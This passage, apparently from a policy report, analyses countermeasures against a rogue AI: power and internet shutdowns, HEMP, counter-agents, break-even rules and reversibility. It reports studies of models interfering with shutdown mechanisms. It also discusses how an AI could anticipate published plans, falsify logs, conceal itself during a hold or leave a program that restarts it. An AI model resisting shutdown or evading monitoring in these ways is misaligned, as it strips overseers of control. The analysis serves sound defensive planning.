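Experiments offer some support for the worry that AI systems will resist shutdown. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* cites a study in which some leading models occasionally interfered with a shutdown mechanism in simple environments when they had not finished a task. A goal of finishing the task would be enough to explain this, without any desire to survive. But interfering with a shutdown already under way is much easier than foreseeing one and preparing for it.

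*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of this kind of evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory.

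They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, and self-preservation and strategic deception the same. The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is improbable. Most of the properties had some positive evidence, but it often came from artificial settings, and no study scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. Researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly.

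Situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was the only property rated "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would change the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". An AI would need some of this awareness to recognise a test or realise that people were about to shut it down. It is hard to tell from the studies whether a model has real self-knowledge or has only memorised text. But memorised text might be enough to foresee a countermeasure, because an AI that has only read about internet shutdowns could still plan for one.

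The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues warn that assessments may lag behind the most capable systems. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because two studies conflicted, but Palisade's experiments with newer models have since produced much higher success rates. Although the review is a good reason to doubt confident claims about current models' goals, it is weak support for planning around an AI that cannot anticipate a shutdown.

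### Publishing plans or keeping them secret

A response can deter an AI only if the AI knows about it, which is one reason to publish plans. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. RAND's public account of its four "Robot Insurgency" exercises revealed that participants did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. The officials who need to fix that problem can learn from the account, although a hostile reader can too. Allies and network operators also need to know a plan before they can rehearse their part, and other nuclear powers might mistake a secret plan for an attack when it is carried out.

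Publishing a plan lowers its expected effectiveness by the gap between its effectiveness against an unprepared AI and a prepared one, multiplied by the increase in the chance that the AI prepares. Suppose that publishing a plan to cut the network raises this chance from 50 to 80 percent. If the gap is 60 percentage points, effectiveness falls by 18 points, so publication is worthwhile only if testing and coordination add more than that. For a manual switch with a gap of 5 points, the same increase lowers effectiveness by only 1.5 points.

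Secrecy is also hard to keep for the measures that need it most. If a plan involves 200 organisations and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 87 percent. The government might never find out that the AI had read the plan. Officials who depend on that many partners should judge the measure by how well it would work against an AI that has prepared for it.

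The sensible compromise is to publish who can order a measure, what legal limits apply and how partners should respond, but to keep keys, passwords and the exact timing secret. Thresholds for automatic circuit-breakers need more care, because an adversarial AI could stay just below a published threshold. Publishing them does little harm if control is lost by accident, since no system is then trying to avoid them.

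## Collateral harm and when it is worth accepting

Even a measure that an AI could not prepare for might be the wrong choice, because it could do more harm than it prevents. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complains that people propose drastic options without considering whether they would create as many problems as they solve. These problems take four forms:

- Direct damage is the equipment that a measure breaks and the people it injures.
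- Knock-on loss of services is everything that stops because it depended on the power, network or equipment that people have taken away.
- Retaliation is harm by other states that regard the measure as an attack on them.
- New dangers are threats that the measure itself creates, such as a counter-agent that escapes control.

Gruetzemacher ranks the kinds of infrastructure an AI depends on by how much collateral harm shutting them down might cause. Data centres rank lowest, followed by networks, robots and factories, and power ranks highest.

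### Losing power

No government has ever blacked out a country to stop an AI, but mainland Spain and Portugal lost power by accident for about ten hours, starting at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the continent in more than 20 years.

The blackout did some direct damage, including to industrial ovens, but most of the harm came from lost services. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to the emergency medical services, none of which had a plan for a blackout. Traffic lights failed, which caused minor accidents and delayed ambulances. Most petrol stations could not pump fuel. Mobile networks became overloaded or lost power, and in some areas people could not get through to the emergency number. Calls to the ambulance service in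 Asturias fell slightly, possibly because people could not reach it.

The official death toll of the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout was eight. Four people died from fires or from the fumes of generators and other improvised sources of light, heat and power, and at least one died because a home ventilator stopped. To look for deaths that officials had missed, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. More than half were among women aged 85 or over. It found no clear increase in Portugal.

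The Spanish figure is uncertain. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths, an increase of 4.2 percent, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than normal to 330 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou also found no clear excess over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

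Estimates of the economic cost differ by a factor of four.

| Source of the estimate | Cost to Spain |
|---|---|
| CaixaBank, from card payments and cash withdrawals | under €400 million |
| Spanish government, preliminary upper limit | €800 million |
| CEOE, the main business lobby | €1.6 billion |

The bank's method explains much of the gap. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* reports that spending fell by 34 percent on the day, but that people made up about half of this over the next two days. The bank subtracted the rebound and assumed that exports, investment and public spending were unaffected, so its estimate leaves out most of what worried the business lobby. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that oil refineries expected to need a week or more to restart fully, and that the meat industry estimated losses of up to €190 million, partly because fridges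 lost power. Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) says that about half of the government's figure came from reduced consumer spending.

That blackout was short and happened in mild weather, and a deliberate one could be much worse. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States was associated with a 25 percent increase in non-accidental deaths and a 122 percent increase in accidental ones. Harm also does not rise in proportion to a blackout's length. Portable oxygen concentrators, for example, have batteries that last between two and eight hours, so all of them would keep working through a one-hour outage but none would last through a ten-hour one. Hospital generators, water tanks and food stocks also run out, but after days or weeks.

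### The dispute over HEMP and the grid

The dispute over HEMP is also mainly about how long a blackout would last. EPRI expected a single detonation to cause a blackout across several states but do lasting damage to few large transformers. The EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study such attacks, was far more pessimistic. In 2017 its former chairman, William Graham, and its chief of staff, Peter Pry, told Congress that a year-long nationwide blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and social collapse.

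These predictions imply very different amounts of harm. If 50 million Americans lost power and deaths among them rose by 25 percent for three days, about 900 extra people would die, whereas nine in ten Americans is about 300 million people.

Much of this gap comes from the assumed length of the blackout. Graham and Pry's figure is an estimate of what might happen if the whole country had no power for a year, not evidence that a pulse would cause such an outage. That depends on how much equipment the pulse would break, and critics think EPRI underestimated the damage because of its tests and the burst height it assumed.

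EPRI's forecast is also a poor guide to an attack on a rogue AI, because EPRI modelled only one detonation. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong field would take 50 to 100 detonations. If many regions lost equipment at the same time, they would compete for the same spare parts and repair crews, and no undamaged region could help them. A government considering such a campaign should therefore plan for a much worse blackout than EPRI forecast, even if it rejects the nine-in-ten figure.

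### Losing the internet

Egypt's government cut off internet access for almost the entire country for five days in early 2011 in response to mass protests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that this cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. The estimate included the revenue that telephone and internet companies lost, but not losses in industries that depended on those companies, such as online trade, tourism and call centres.

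That makes the estimate a minimum even for Egypt, and it would be far below the cost of a worldwide shutdown today. Egyptians in 2011 depended much less on the internet than people in rich countries now do. The government also left one provider, which served the stock exchange, connected for the first few days. The rest of the world was still online, so foreign banks, suppliers and software companies kept working normally.

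Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations among the functions that depend on the internet. Gruetzemacher is particularly worried about supply chains, since shops and warehouses use networks to order and track goods. He thinks a disruption lasting days could cause severe shortages, and says nothing comparable has happened before. There is therefore no good basis for estimating the worldwide cost. Scaling Egypt's daily cost up to the world economy would assume that each country could still get help from the others.

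Cutting off a region's power is also likely to interrupt digital services well outside it. During the blackout in Spain, online spending fell even in places that still had electricity, probably because servers on the mainland were down.

### Retaliation by other states

A HEMP campaign with global reach would require the United States to use nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure. Vermeer argues that without some multilateral communication and a credible signal of what the United States was doing, this would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Other nuclear powers might respond with their own weapons, and he does not rule out American allies doing so. The United States would then face nuclear retaliation, in place of the AI, as a threat to its existence.

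A high-altitude nuclear burst meant to disable a rogue AI could look like a first strike, because a country planning a nuclear attack might begin with the same kind of burst to disable its enemy's radar and communications. Foreign leaders who saw the missiles coming would have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack. If the pulse had already damaged their warning systems, they would know even less, and they might fear losing the ability to retaliate if they waited.

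A false alarm in January 1995 shows how this could go wrong. Russian radar operators thought a rocket launched by Norwegian and American scientists to study the northern lights might be an American missile, possibly one meant to blind them with a high-altitude burst before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the Russians concluded that the rocket was not heading for them. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

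That was one unarmed rocket, during a period of fairly good relations. Dozens of real warheads would be much harder to explain. An American president could call other leaders first, but they would have to believe that the warheads would explode high above their countries and not on their cities. They might also reasonably object to the explosions because they would knock out their power grids.

Even a small chance that a HEMP campaign would start a nuclear war would account for most of its expected harm. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. If the campaign had a 1 percent chance of starting such a war, that risk alone would add 50 million expected deaths. The real chance could easily be higher.

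Milder measures could provoke other states too. Gruetzemacher notes that countries fighting a globally distributed AI would have to either coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty. Disabling network equipment abroad or sending counter-agents into foreign computers would violate sovereignty, though it would be much less likely to lead to nuclear war.

### Counter-agents that people cannot control

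A hunter/killer AI would probably do less immediate damage than HEMP or an internet shutdown. The main danger is that people would have released a second AI that can break into computers, stay there and resist removal.

Vermeer worries that the limits that keep a hunter under control could also make it lose. Removing them makes the hunter more likely to win but gives people less reason to think they could stop it afterwards. A separate AI could supervise the hunter, but Vermeer thinks this might also make the hunter too weak to compete.

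His reply, that the hunter could have far more computing power than the rogue AI, works only if the extra power makes up for the limits. Suppose an AI's strength rises by one step each time its computing power increases tenfold, and the limits lower the hunter's strength by two steps. The hunter would then need 100 times as much computing power as the rogue AI just to match it. If the limits lowered its strength by four steps, the hunter would need 10,000 times as much, which might not be available.

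Vermeer does not mention that a hunter needing large data centres to work well is also easier to stop, because its owners can turn those data centres off. People should therefore prefer a hunter that relies heavily on central computing to one that can operate independently on every machine it enters. However, a centralised hunter needs a working network, so it could not operate during an internet shutdown.

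Digital vermin may be harder to get rid of. Vermeer treats a kill switch for them as optional, partly because officials might care more about stopping the rogue AI than about recovering afterwards. Without one, the self-modifying programs might keep using up the world's computing power long after the rogue AI was gone.

Counter-agents can also do harm while working largely as intended. In August 2003, the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. But Welchia produced so much traffic while searching for more machines that it overloaded networks, disrupting check-in at Air Canada and, the following month, the system the US State Department used to screen visa applicants.

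Welchia had a much easier task than a hunter/killer AI would. Blaster did not adapt or fight back, and Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004. Welchia still caused serious disruption, because its author had not tested it on the networks it would enter and did not have their owners' permission. People should therefore limit the traffic that counter-agents produce and test them on realistic networks, as well as making sure they stay under control.

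### Whether the AI or humanity loses more

Vermeer's proposed test for a HEMP attack is whether it would reduce the AI's ability to threaten people by more than it reduces people's ability to keep responding. If an AI has shielded robots or can restore itself from backups, a country that destroys its own computers, telecommunications and power loses the tools it needs to fight what remains of the AI.

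The test is easiest to see as a ratio. Let h be the share of people's capacity to respond that is left after the measure, and a the share of the AI's capacity that is left. The balance between them changes by a factor of

h ÷ a.

If a pulse leaves the AI with 40 percent of its capacity and people with 20 percent of theirs, the factor is 0.5. The AI is much weaker, but people are only half as strong relative to it as they were before. If shutting down a group of data centres leaves the AI with the same 40 percent and people with 95 percent, the factor is about 2.4.

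HEMP would probably fail this test. The large computing facilities an AI would want to use are likely to have better shielding than most buildings, and often have their own generators, while most homes, shops and clinics have neither shielding nor generators. An internet shutdown is harder to judge. It would stop the AI from coordinating its copies, but people would also have to coordinate without the internet. The blackout in Spain suggests they would find this difficult. Some ambulance services had older radios that could have worked without the mobile network, but staff rarely used them and often did not know how.

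How quickly each side recovers matters as well as the initial damage. If the AI can rebuild in a week and people need a year, a measure that seemed to favour people at first will soon give the AI the advantage.

A measure can pass the relative test and still be unacceptable. It could cripple the AI and leave the government and army almost unharmed, yet kill millions of people who had no part in the response. The test helps estimate whether a measure would work, but officials still have to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm.

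### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and L the loss it would cause if nobody acted. If officials do nothing, the expected loss is pL. If they use a measure with effectiveness e, they cause collateral harm C in any case, and the catastrophe still happens with probability p(1 − e). The expected loss is then

C + p(1 − e)L.

Acting is worthwhile when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

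p·e·L > C.

The break-even probability is therefore C ÷ (eL). Suppose that the AI would kill 1,000 million people and the measure would kill 200 million.

| Effectiveness (e) | Expected deaths prevented if the threat is certain | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 million | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 300 million | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 100 million | unattainable |

In this example, a measure that always works is worth using if there is more than a one in five chance that the threat is real. If it works 30 percent of the time, officials need to be at least two-thirds sure that the threat is real. At 10 percent, the measure would be expected to kill twice as many people as it saves, even if the threat were certain. No amount of evidence about the threat can justify a measure that works less than 20 percent of the time (C ÷ L).

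Better detection alone cannot make HEMP a good option, because it can raise p but does nothing about shielded buildings or places the pulse never reaches.

C should be an average over all possible outcomes, including unlikely disasters such as nuclear war. Officials who count only the harm from a typical outcome will set the break-even probability too low.

The rule also assumes that the alternative is to do nothing. If a milder measure could prevent part of the loss, a drastic one should get credit only for the additional loss it would prevent.

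### Proportionality

Gruetzemacher suggests the simpler rule that officials should use a class of measures once the damage from an incident is of roughly the same order of magnitude as the damage the measures would do. In the notation above, this means acting when L is about as large as C.

Gruetzemacher's threshold leaves out both e and p. In the example with 1,000 million and 200 million deaths, the incident kills five times as many people as the measure, so the measure would meet the threshold. But if the measure works 30 percent of the time and there is a 50 percent chance that the threat is real, it saves 150 million people on average and kills 200 million. The two rules agree only if officials are certain of the threat and the measure is certain to work.

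Gruetzemacher partly makes up for this by requiring extremely high confidence, in effect a p close to one, before officials use the most severe measures. But this requirement still leaves out effectiveness, e. If p is one, the incident has to be at least 1 ÷ e times as bad as the measure, so a measure that works a tenth of the time is justified only if the incident is at least ten times as bad.

It is also unclear whether the threshold refers to damage already done or damage still to come. Damage already done is easier to measure, which helps in a crisis, when people will disagree about any forecast. But a countermeasure can prevent only future damage, so past damage is best used as evidence of what will happen next. Suppose an incident has killed 10,000 people, the death toll doubles every day, and the countermeasure would kill a million. Waiting for the death toll to reach a million would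 take nearly a week, and about 990,000 more people would die in that time.

### Whether extreme stakes justify any harm

If a rogue AI could cause human extinction, L is so large that almost any measure seems to pass the break-even rule. If the AI would kall all eight billion people and a measure would kill ten million, the measure is worthwhile when p·e is more than one in 800. Counting a trillion future people who might live if humanity survives lowers that threshold to about one in 100,000.

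In one respect the ordinary rule even understates the case for acting. It adds the measure's harm to the catastrophe's, but an AI that kills everyone would also kill the people whom a failed measure had harmed. If collateral harm counts only when humanity survives, acting is worthwhile when

p·e·L > C(1 − p(1 − e)).

Suppose that the 1,000 million people in the earlier example are everyone alive. The break-even probability at an effectiveness of 0.3 then falls from 0.67 to 0.45. At an effectiveness of 0.1, where no probability was high enough before, it is now 0.71. People who are almost certain to die have little to lose from a desperate measure, which is a good argument for keeping such measures available. That argument is much less convincing when extinction is unlikely.

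When probabilities are tiny, the calculation depends on numbers that nobody can estimate. No available evidence could show whether a measure's chance of saving humanity is one in 100,000 or one in ten million, yet the answer in the example with future generations depends on which is correct. In a related problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger gets money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. If a government reasoned this way, a hostile state or an AI could invent an extinction threat to trick it into wrecking its own country.

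A countermeasure may also carry a small chance of catastrophe. If a HEMP campaign has a one in 1,000 chance of starting a war that ends in extinction, it is a bad way to remove a one in 100,000 chance of extinction. Anyone who gives extreme outcomes this much weight has to count those a measure might cause as well as those it might prevent. This favours measures with very little chance of making things catastrophically worse, such as shutting down data centres, over the most destructive ones.

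False alarms are a more practical objection. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes this point about a simple emergency stop that anyone present can use. People may use it without good reason, and because it takes effect at once, it can injure riders. Using a drastic countermeasure by mistake could injure millions of people. A government that acted whenever the chance of extinction reached one in 800 would be wrong 799 times for each time it was right. If each use killed ten million people, it would kill about as many people as it saved.

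As with circuit-breakers, even good monitoring will produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 suspicious incidents is a real catastrophe in the making, and that a monitoring system flags 99 percent of the real ones and 1 percent of the others. A flagged incident then has only about a 9 percent chance of being real, which is far too low to justify the measure with a break-even probability of 0.67. If a second system with the same accuracy and independent errors also flags the incident, the chance rises to about 91 percent, which is high enough. Two systems that rely on the same logs are not independent, particularly if the AI can falsify those logs.

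The calculation also treats the people a blackout kills as interchangeable with the people it saves. A patient on a home ventilator has not agreed to die for everyone else. People in other countries could not even vote for or against the government that cuts off their power. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. On that view, a government should not impose harm merely because doing so would slightly reduce the total harm.

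This objection does not rule out drastic measures altogether. Doing nothing also exposes people to a danger they did not agree to, and the patient on the ventilator would probably die in an extinction too. One way to take it seriously is to give the harm a government causes extra weight k, so that acting requires

p·e·L > k·C.

With k at 3, C at 200 and L at 1,000, a perfectly effective measure is acceptable only if the threat has at least a 60 percent chance of being real, and a measure that works 30 percent of the time is never acceptable. Nobody can say exactly what k should be, but legislators could debate in public, before a crisis, which harms a government may impose, who must receive help first and who will get compensation. This would be better than leaving a few officials to decide in secret, though it would not amount to individual consent.

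Extreme stakes can justify very serious harm, but only when the evidence shows that the threat is probable and the measure has a good chance of working.

### Preparing food, medicine and power

Preparation can reduce the harm from a shutdown and so change which measures are worth using. If it cuts C from 200 to 50 in the original example, the break-even probability at an effectiveness of 0.3 falls from 0.67 to 0.17. At an effectiveness of 0.1, no probability is high enough to break even without preparation, but 0.5 is enough with it. Preparation also improves the balance in Vermeer's relative test, because people who have food, power and working radios can keep responding.

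Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no country has acted on this research. Food stocks need to be close to where people live, since a shutdown could also stop the lorries and the systems that direct them. He also mentions medical supply chains and energy, and warns that losing natural gas could be especially dangerous in cold countries in winter.

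Drawing on the experience in Spain, Castro-Delgado and colleagues recommend cheaper steps. They want emergency services to keep records of patients who use medical equipment at home, so that they know whom to reach first. They also recommend generators and fuel reserves for these services, satellite phones and analogue radios, procedures that work on paper, and regular drills for a widespread power cut. All of this would be useful in an ordinary blackout, so a government could justify the spending even if it doubted the risk from rogue AI.

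But lower harm per use does not guarantee lower harm overall. Gruetzemacher sees prepared leaders' greater willingness to act as a benefit. It would be in a real emergency, but those leaders might also act more readily on false alarms. If preparation cuts C from 200 to 50 but officials respond to five times as many false alarms, the total harm from those responses rises by a quarter. Governments should therefore keep the standard of evidence high even after a shutdown becomes easier to survive.

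Officials should be careful about whose power they protect. Generators lower the harm from a blackout when they supply hospitals, but those at data centres may keep the rogue AI running. In an emergency, fuel deliveries should go first to hospitals, water plants and food distributors, and officials should be able to withhold fuel from data centres until they know what is running there.

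## Whether a measure can be undone

Food stocks and generator fuel eventually run out, so the harm from a shutdown depends heavily on how long it lasts. To end it, officials need a way to stop the measure, people have to repair whatever it broke, and the AI must not return when normal services do. One of these requirements may be easy to meet while another is nearly impossible. For example, an engineer might be able to reconnect a network in minutes, but doing so could also reconnect the AI.

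| Measure | Can people stop it? | Can they repair the damage? | Can they return to normal without bringing the AI back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown by the developer or operator | Yes, quickly | Mostly, since the machines are intact | Only if the developer has fixed the fault and controls every copy |
| Cutting grid power | Yes, but a whole grid takes time to restart | Usually within days if the equipment survives | Not before neutralisation, because stored copies survive |
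| Internet shutdown | Yes, if people disconnected equipment without destroying it | Within days, or weeks for broken cables | Not before neutralisation, because copies can coordinate again |
| HEMP | No | Possibly not for years | Only if no copy survived |
| Counter-agents | Only with a working stop command or a fixed lifetime | Owners may have to clean every machine | Yes, if the counter-agents removed the AI |

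A HEMP attack can be undone only by repairing the damage. The repairs are dangerous because any surviving copy of the AI could use the restored substations and data centres.

Reversibility also depends on how people carry out a measure. Vermeer mentions that a government could destroy the sites where networks meet instead of disconnecting them, which would be much harder to undo. Broken submarine cables need a specialised repair ship. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the repair took more than five weeks. If dozens of cables were broken at once, they would have to wait for the same few ships.

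### Restarting networks and power grids

Even an undamaged network can be difficult to restart. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. According to the company's account, the outage also disabled the internal tools engineers would normally have used to fix it. Facebook had to send people into the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them. They brought services back gradually, because a sudden surge of traffic could have caused more crashes. After a worldwide shutdown, every network company would face these problems at once.

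Power grids are hard to restart because most power stations need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few stations that can start on their own, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to start the others. They reconnect customers in small steps, since the grid can collapse again if supply and demand differ too much.

| Blackout | Damage to equipment | Time to restore power |
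|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1989 | Limited | About 9 hours for most customers |
| North-eastern United States and Ontario, 2003 | Little | Up to 4 days in parts of the United States |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | A hurricane destroyed much of the grid | About 11 months for the last customers |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Little | More than 15 hours for the whole Spanish transmission network |

The Quebec blackout is the closest of these to a HEMP attack because a solar storm caused it by inducing currents in long power lines, much as E3 would. It suggests that a grid can recover quickly from such currents if they do little lasting damage.

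Puerto Rico's grid has no connection to any other, but the grids in the other three blackouts had working neighbours. Spanish operators drew power from France and Morocco to restart their grid. A government that blacked out a whole continent would have no such help. A planned shutdown should be easier to reverse than an accident, though, because operators could choose the order of disconnection and keep a few stations running for the restart.

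Restoring power after a blackout does not undo all the harm. Spain's grid was working again within a day, but the blackout had probably killed more than a hundred people.

### Replacing large transformers

Recovery would take much longer if a measure destroyed large transformers, which raise and lower the voltage for long-distance transmission. They can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2024 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for a new one at 80 to 210 weeks, or roughly one and a half to four years.

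Those waiting times are for peacetime orders, and new data centres are already straining supply. In Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the equipment needed for new grid capacity is not available on the scale required. He meant grid equipment in general, so this is only weak evidence about transformers.

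Spares could shorten the wait dramatically. In a 2012 exercise, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. But a large attack could use up the spares. Suppose a country has 30 suitable spares and its suppliers can deliver another 100 transformers a year. It could replace 20 destroyed transformers within weeks, but replacing 300 would take 2.7 years. Whether the damage from a pulse is reversible in practice therefore depends on how much equipment it would break, which EPRI and its critics dispute.

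### Cleaning up after counter-agents and the AI

Digital vermin without a kill switch might keep running for years, as the Conficker worm did. Even counter-agents that stop on command would leave owners with cleanup to do. An owner might not be able to tell whether a counter-agent or the rogue AI had changed something on a computer. The safe response would be to erase the computer and reinstall everything, which is reasonable for a laptop but could seriously disrupt a hospital or a factory.

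People would also have to deal with whatever the AI had done before they stopped it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that switching off the original system may not stop the wider process, because other people and systems may already have acted on its output. If the AI had moved money, placed orders or given instructions to other programs, somebody would have to trace and reverse those actions separately.

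### Neutralising the AI before lifting containment

As Gruetzemacher argues, authorities should neutralise the threat before relaxing containment, because restoring power or networks would otherwise restore the danger too. People could even be worse off than before the shutdown, since the AI may have learned from its failed attempt.

Lifting containment could bring the danger back even if every copy of the AI had stopped running. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that leaves behind a simple program, which follows the news and restarts the AI once reports suggest that the restrictions are ending.

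He suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode", in which people can run diagnostics before allowing normal operation. Authorities could also replace a more harmful form of containment with a milder one. For example, if they had cut the power, they could disconnect the networks before restoring power. Water pumps, fridges and most hospital equipment would work again, but it would still be hard for the AI's copies to reach each other.

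Restoration in stages has already happened in a much easier case. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier to block a known method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic controlled the models throughout and knew which flaw to fix. With a rogue AI, authorities might have neither advantage, and an adversarial AI could appear harmless until they had lifted the last restriction.

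The law gives little guidance on restarting a system after it has been stopped. *The Law of Stop* surveyed 40 governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop an AI, and none fully specified when it may operate again. California's proposals might create another problem, because a court could temporarily suspend a shutdown order before anyone had neutralised the AI.

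If authorities cannot confirm that the AI is gone, Gruetzemacher's extreme alternative is to keep some containment indefinitely or replace the equipment. People could begin to rebuild while the AI was only contained, but he expects recovery to be much easier once it is completely neutralised.

Whether to keep containment in place depends on what people do with the time. Suppose there is a 9 percent chance that copies of the AI remain, its return would cause a loss of 1,000, and each week of containment causes a loss of 5. Lifting containment immediately has an expected loss of 90. If people could replace all the vulnerable equipment in ten weeks, they would lose only 50 by waiting and would remove the danger. If they learned nothing and replaced nothing in that time, they would lose 50 and still face an expected loss of 90.

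Gruetzemacher also thinks people should judge a recovery by whether it preserves their ability to change course, as well as by its speed. A government could restore every service and still keep the emergency powers it had taken, so the political effects of the measure might be permanent.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a precise argument for preferring reversible steps. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when people will later learn more about the costs and benefits. Preserving it for now has an extra value, because people can still choose to develop it after they learn more, whereas they cannot undo development.

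Claude Henry similarly found in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that decision-makers who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Neither result depends on decision-makers disliking risk. But the extra value of a reversible option exists only if new information arrives in time and could change the decision.

A temporary hold on an AI could have this kind of value. Suppose a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real (p = 0.1) and would cause a loss of 1,000 (L) if it is. A drastic measure would cause a loss of 200 and is certain to work if officials use it at once. They could instead impose a hold, perhaps by pausing the suspected facilities, which would cause a loss of 10 and reveal whether the threat is real. They would then use the drastic measure only if it is.

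| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 × 1,000 | 100 |
| Use the drastic measure now | 200 | 200 |
| Hold, then act only if the threat is real | 10 + 0.1 × 200 | 30 |

By the break-even rule, the drastic measure is not worth using immediately, because the threat would have to be at least 20 percent likely. The hold still makes the measure useful, since officials incur the loss of 200 only in the one case in ten where they need the measure. If the hold added a loss of 10 a day, it could last almost eight days and still be better than doing nothing.

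The hold also does not have to be perfectly informative. Suppose it reveals a real threat with probability d, never raises a false alarm, and officials do nothing if it reveals no threat. The expected loss is then

10 + 0.1 × (200d + 1,000(1 − d)) = 110 − 80d.

A hold that exposes half of real threats gives an expected loss of 70. An AI that is good at concealing itself could bring that share below one in eight, and the hold would then be worse than doing nothing.

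Officials can use a hold only if one is available. Lieu, arguing for his AI Kill Switch Act, complained that in June 2026 the government had "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. RAND similarly recommends that developers prepare flexible, rapid containment measures.

### When delay is irreversible

A hold could also warn the AI and give it time to prepare. Let s be the probability that the drastic measure still works after the hold. If the threat is real, officials pay 200 for the measure and still suffer the loss of 1,000 with probability 1 − s. The expected loss from holding is then

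10 + 0.1 × (200 + 1,000(1 − s)) = 130 − 100s.

This is lower than the 100 from doing nothing only if s exceeds 0.3. If s is below 0.2, the drastic measure is no longer worth using even when officials know the threat is real. Leaving it unused would then give an expected loss of 110, which includes the loss from a hold that revealed a danger they could no longer stop.

The best choice also depends on how likely the threat was to begin with. If the other numbers stay the same, holding is better than both alternatives only when that initial probability is within a certain range.

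| Chance that the measure still works after a hold (s) | Threat probabilities for which holding is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 to 95 percent |
| 0.5 | 3.3 to 27 percent |
| 0.3 | 10 to 21 percent |
| 0.25 or less | None |

If a hold does not make a drastic measure less effective, officials should nearly always investigate before using it. If a hold halves the measure's effectiveness, they should act at once when the threat is more than about 27 percent likely. If it cuts effectiveness to a quarter or less, they should choose immediately between acting and doing nothing.

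Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because the wilderness will still be there next year, but the opportunity to stop a rogue AI may not last. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while AI systems are confined to data centres, but says that tracking down rogue AIs could be effectively impossible. In Gruetzemacher's terms, delay can turn an incident where regaining control is extremely costly into one where it is impossible, and the decision to wait would then be irreversible too.

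Climate economists have met the same difficulty. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that investment in cutting emissions can be hard to recover, which favours waiting, while greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which favours acting early. Irreversibility alone does not settle whether to wait or act.

How long officials can wait before using a drastic measure against a rogue AI depends largely on how quickly its chance of working falls. If that chance started at 100 percent and halved every 12 hours, it would fall to 30 percent after about 21 hours, and a longer delay would be worse than doing nothing in the example. If it halved every two hours, officials would have only about three and a half hours to investigate.

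This objection is strongest when officials only watch a suspected AI and leave it free to spread. A hold that isolates the suspected machines would probably alert the AI, but would also limit what it could do with the warning. But if copies were already running elsewhere, the warning might help the AI more than the isolation helped the officials.

Some precautions could slow an AI without alerting it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and online job platforms, which a rogue AI might use to acquire resources. If these checks were already routine, an AI that failed one would have little reason to think anyone suspected it, and officials would have more time to find out whether the threat was real.

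## How the criteria trade off when measures are compared

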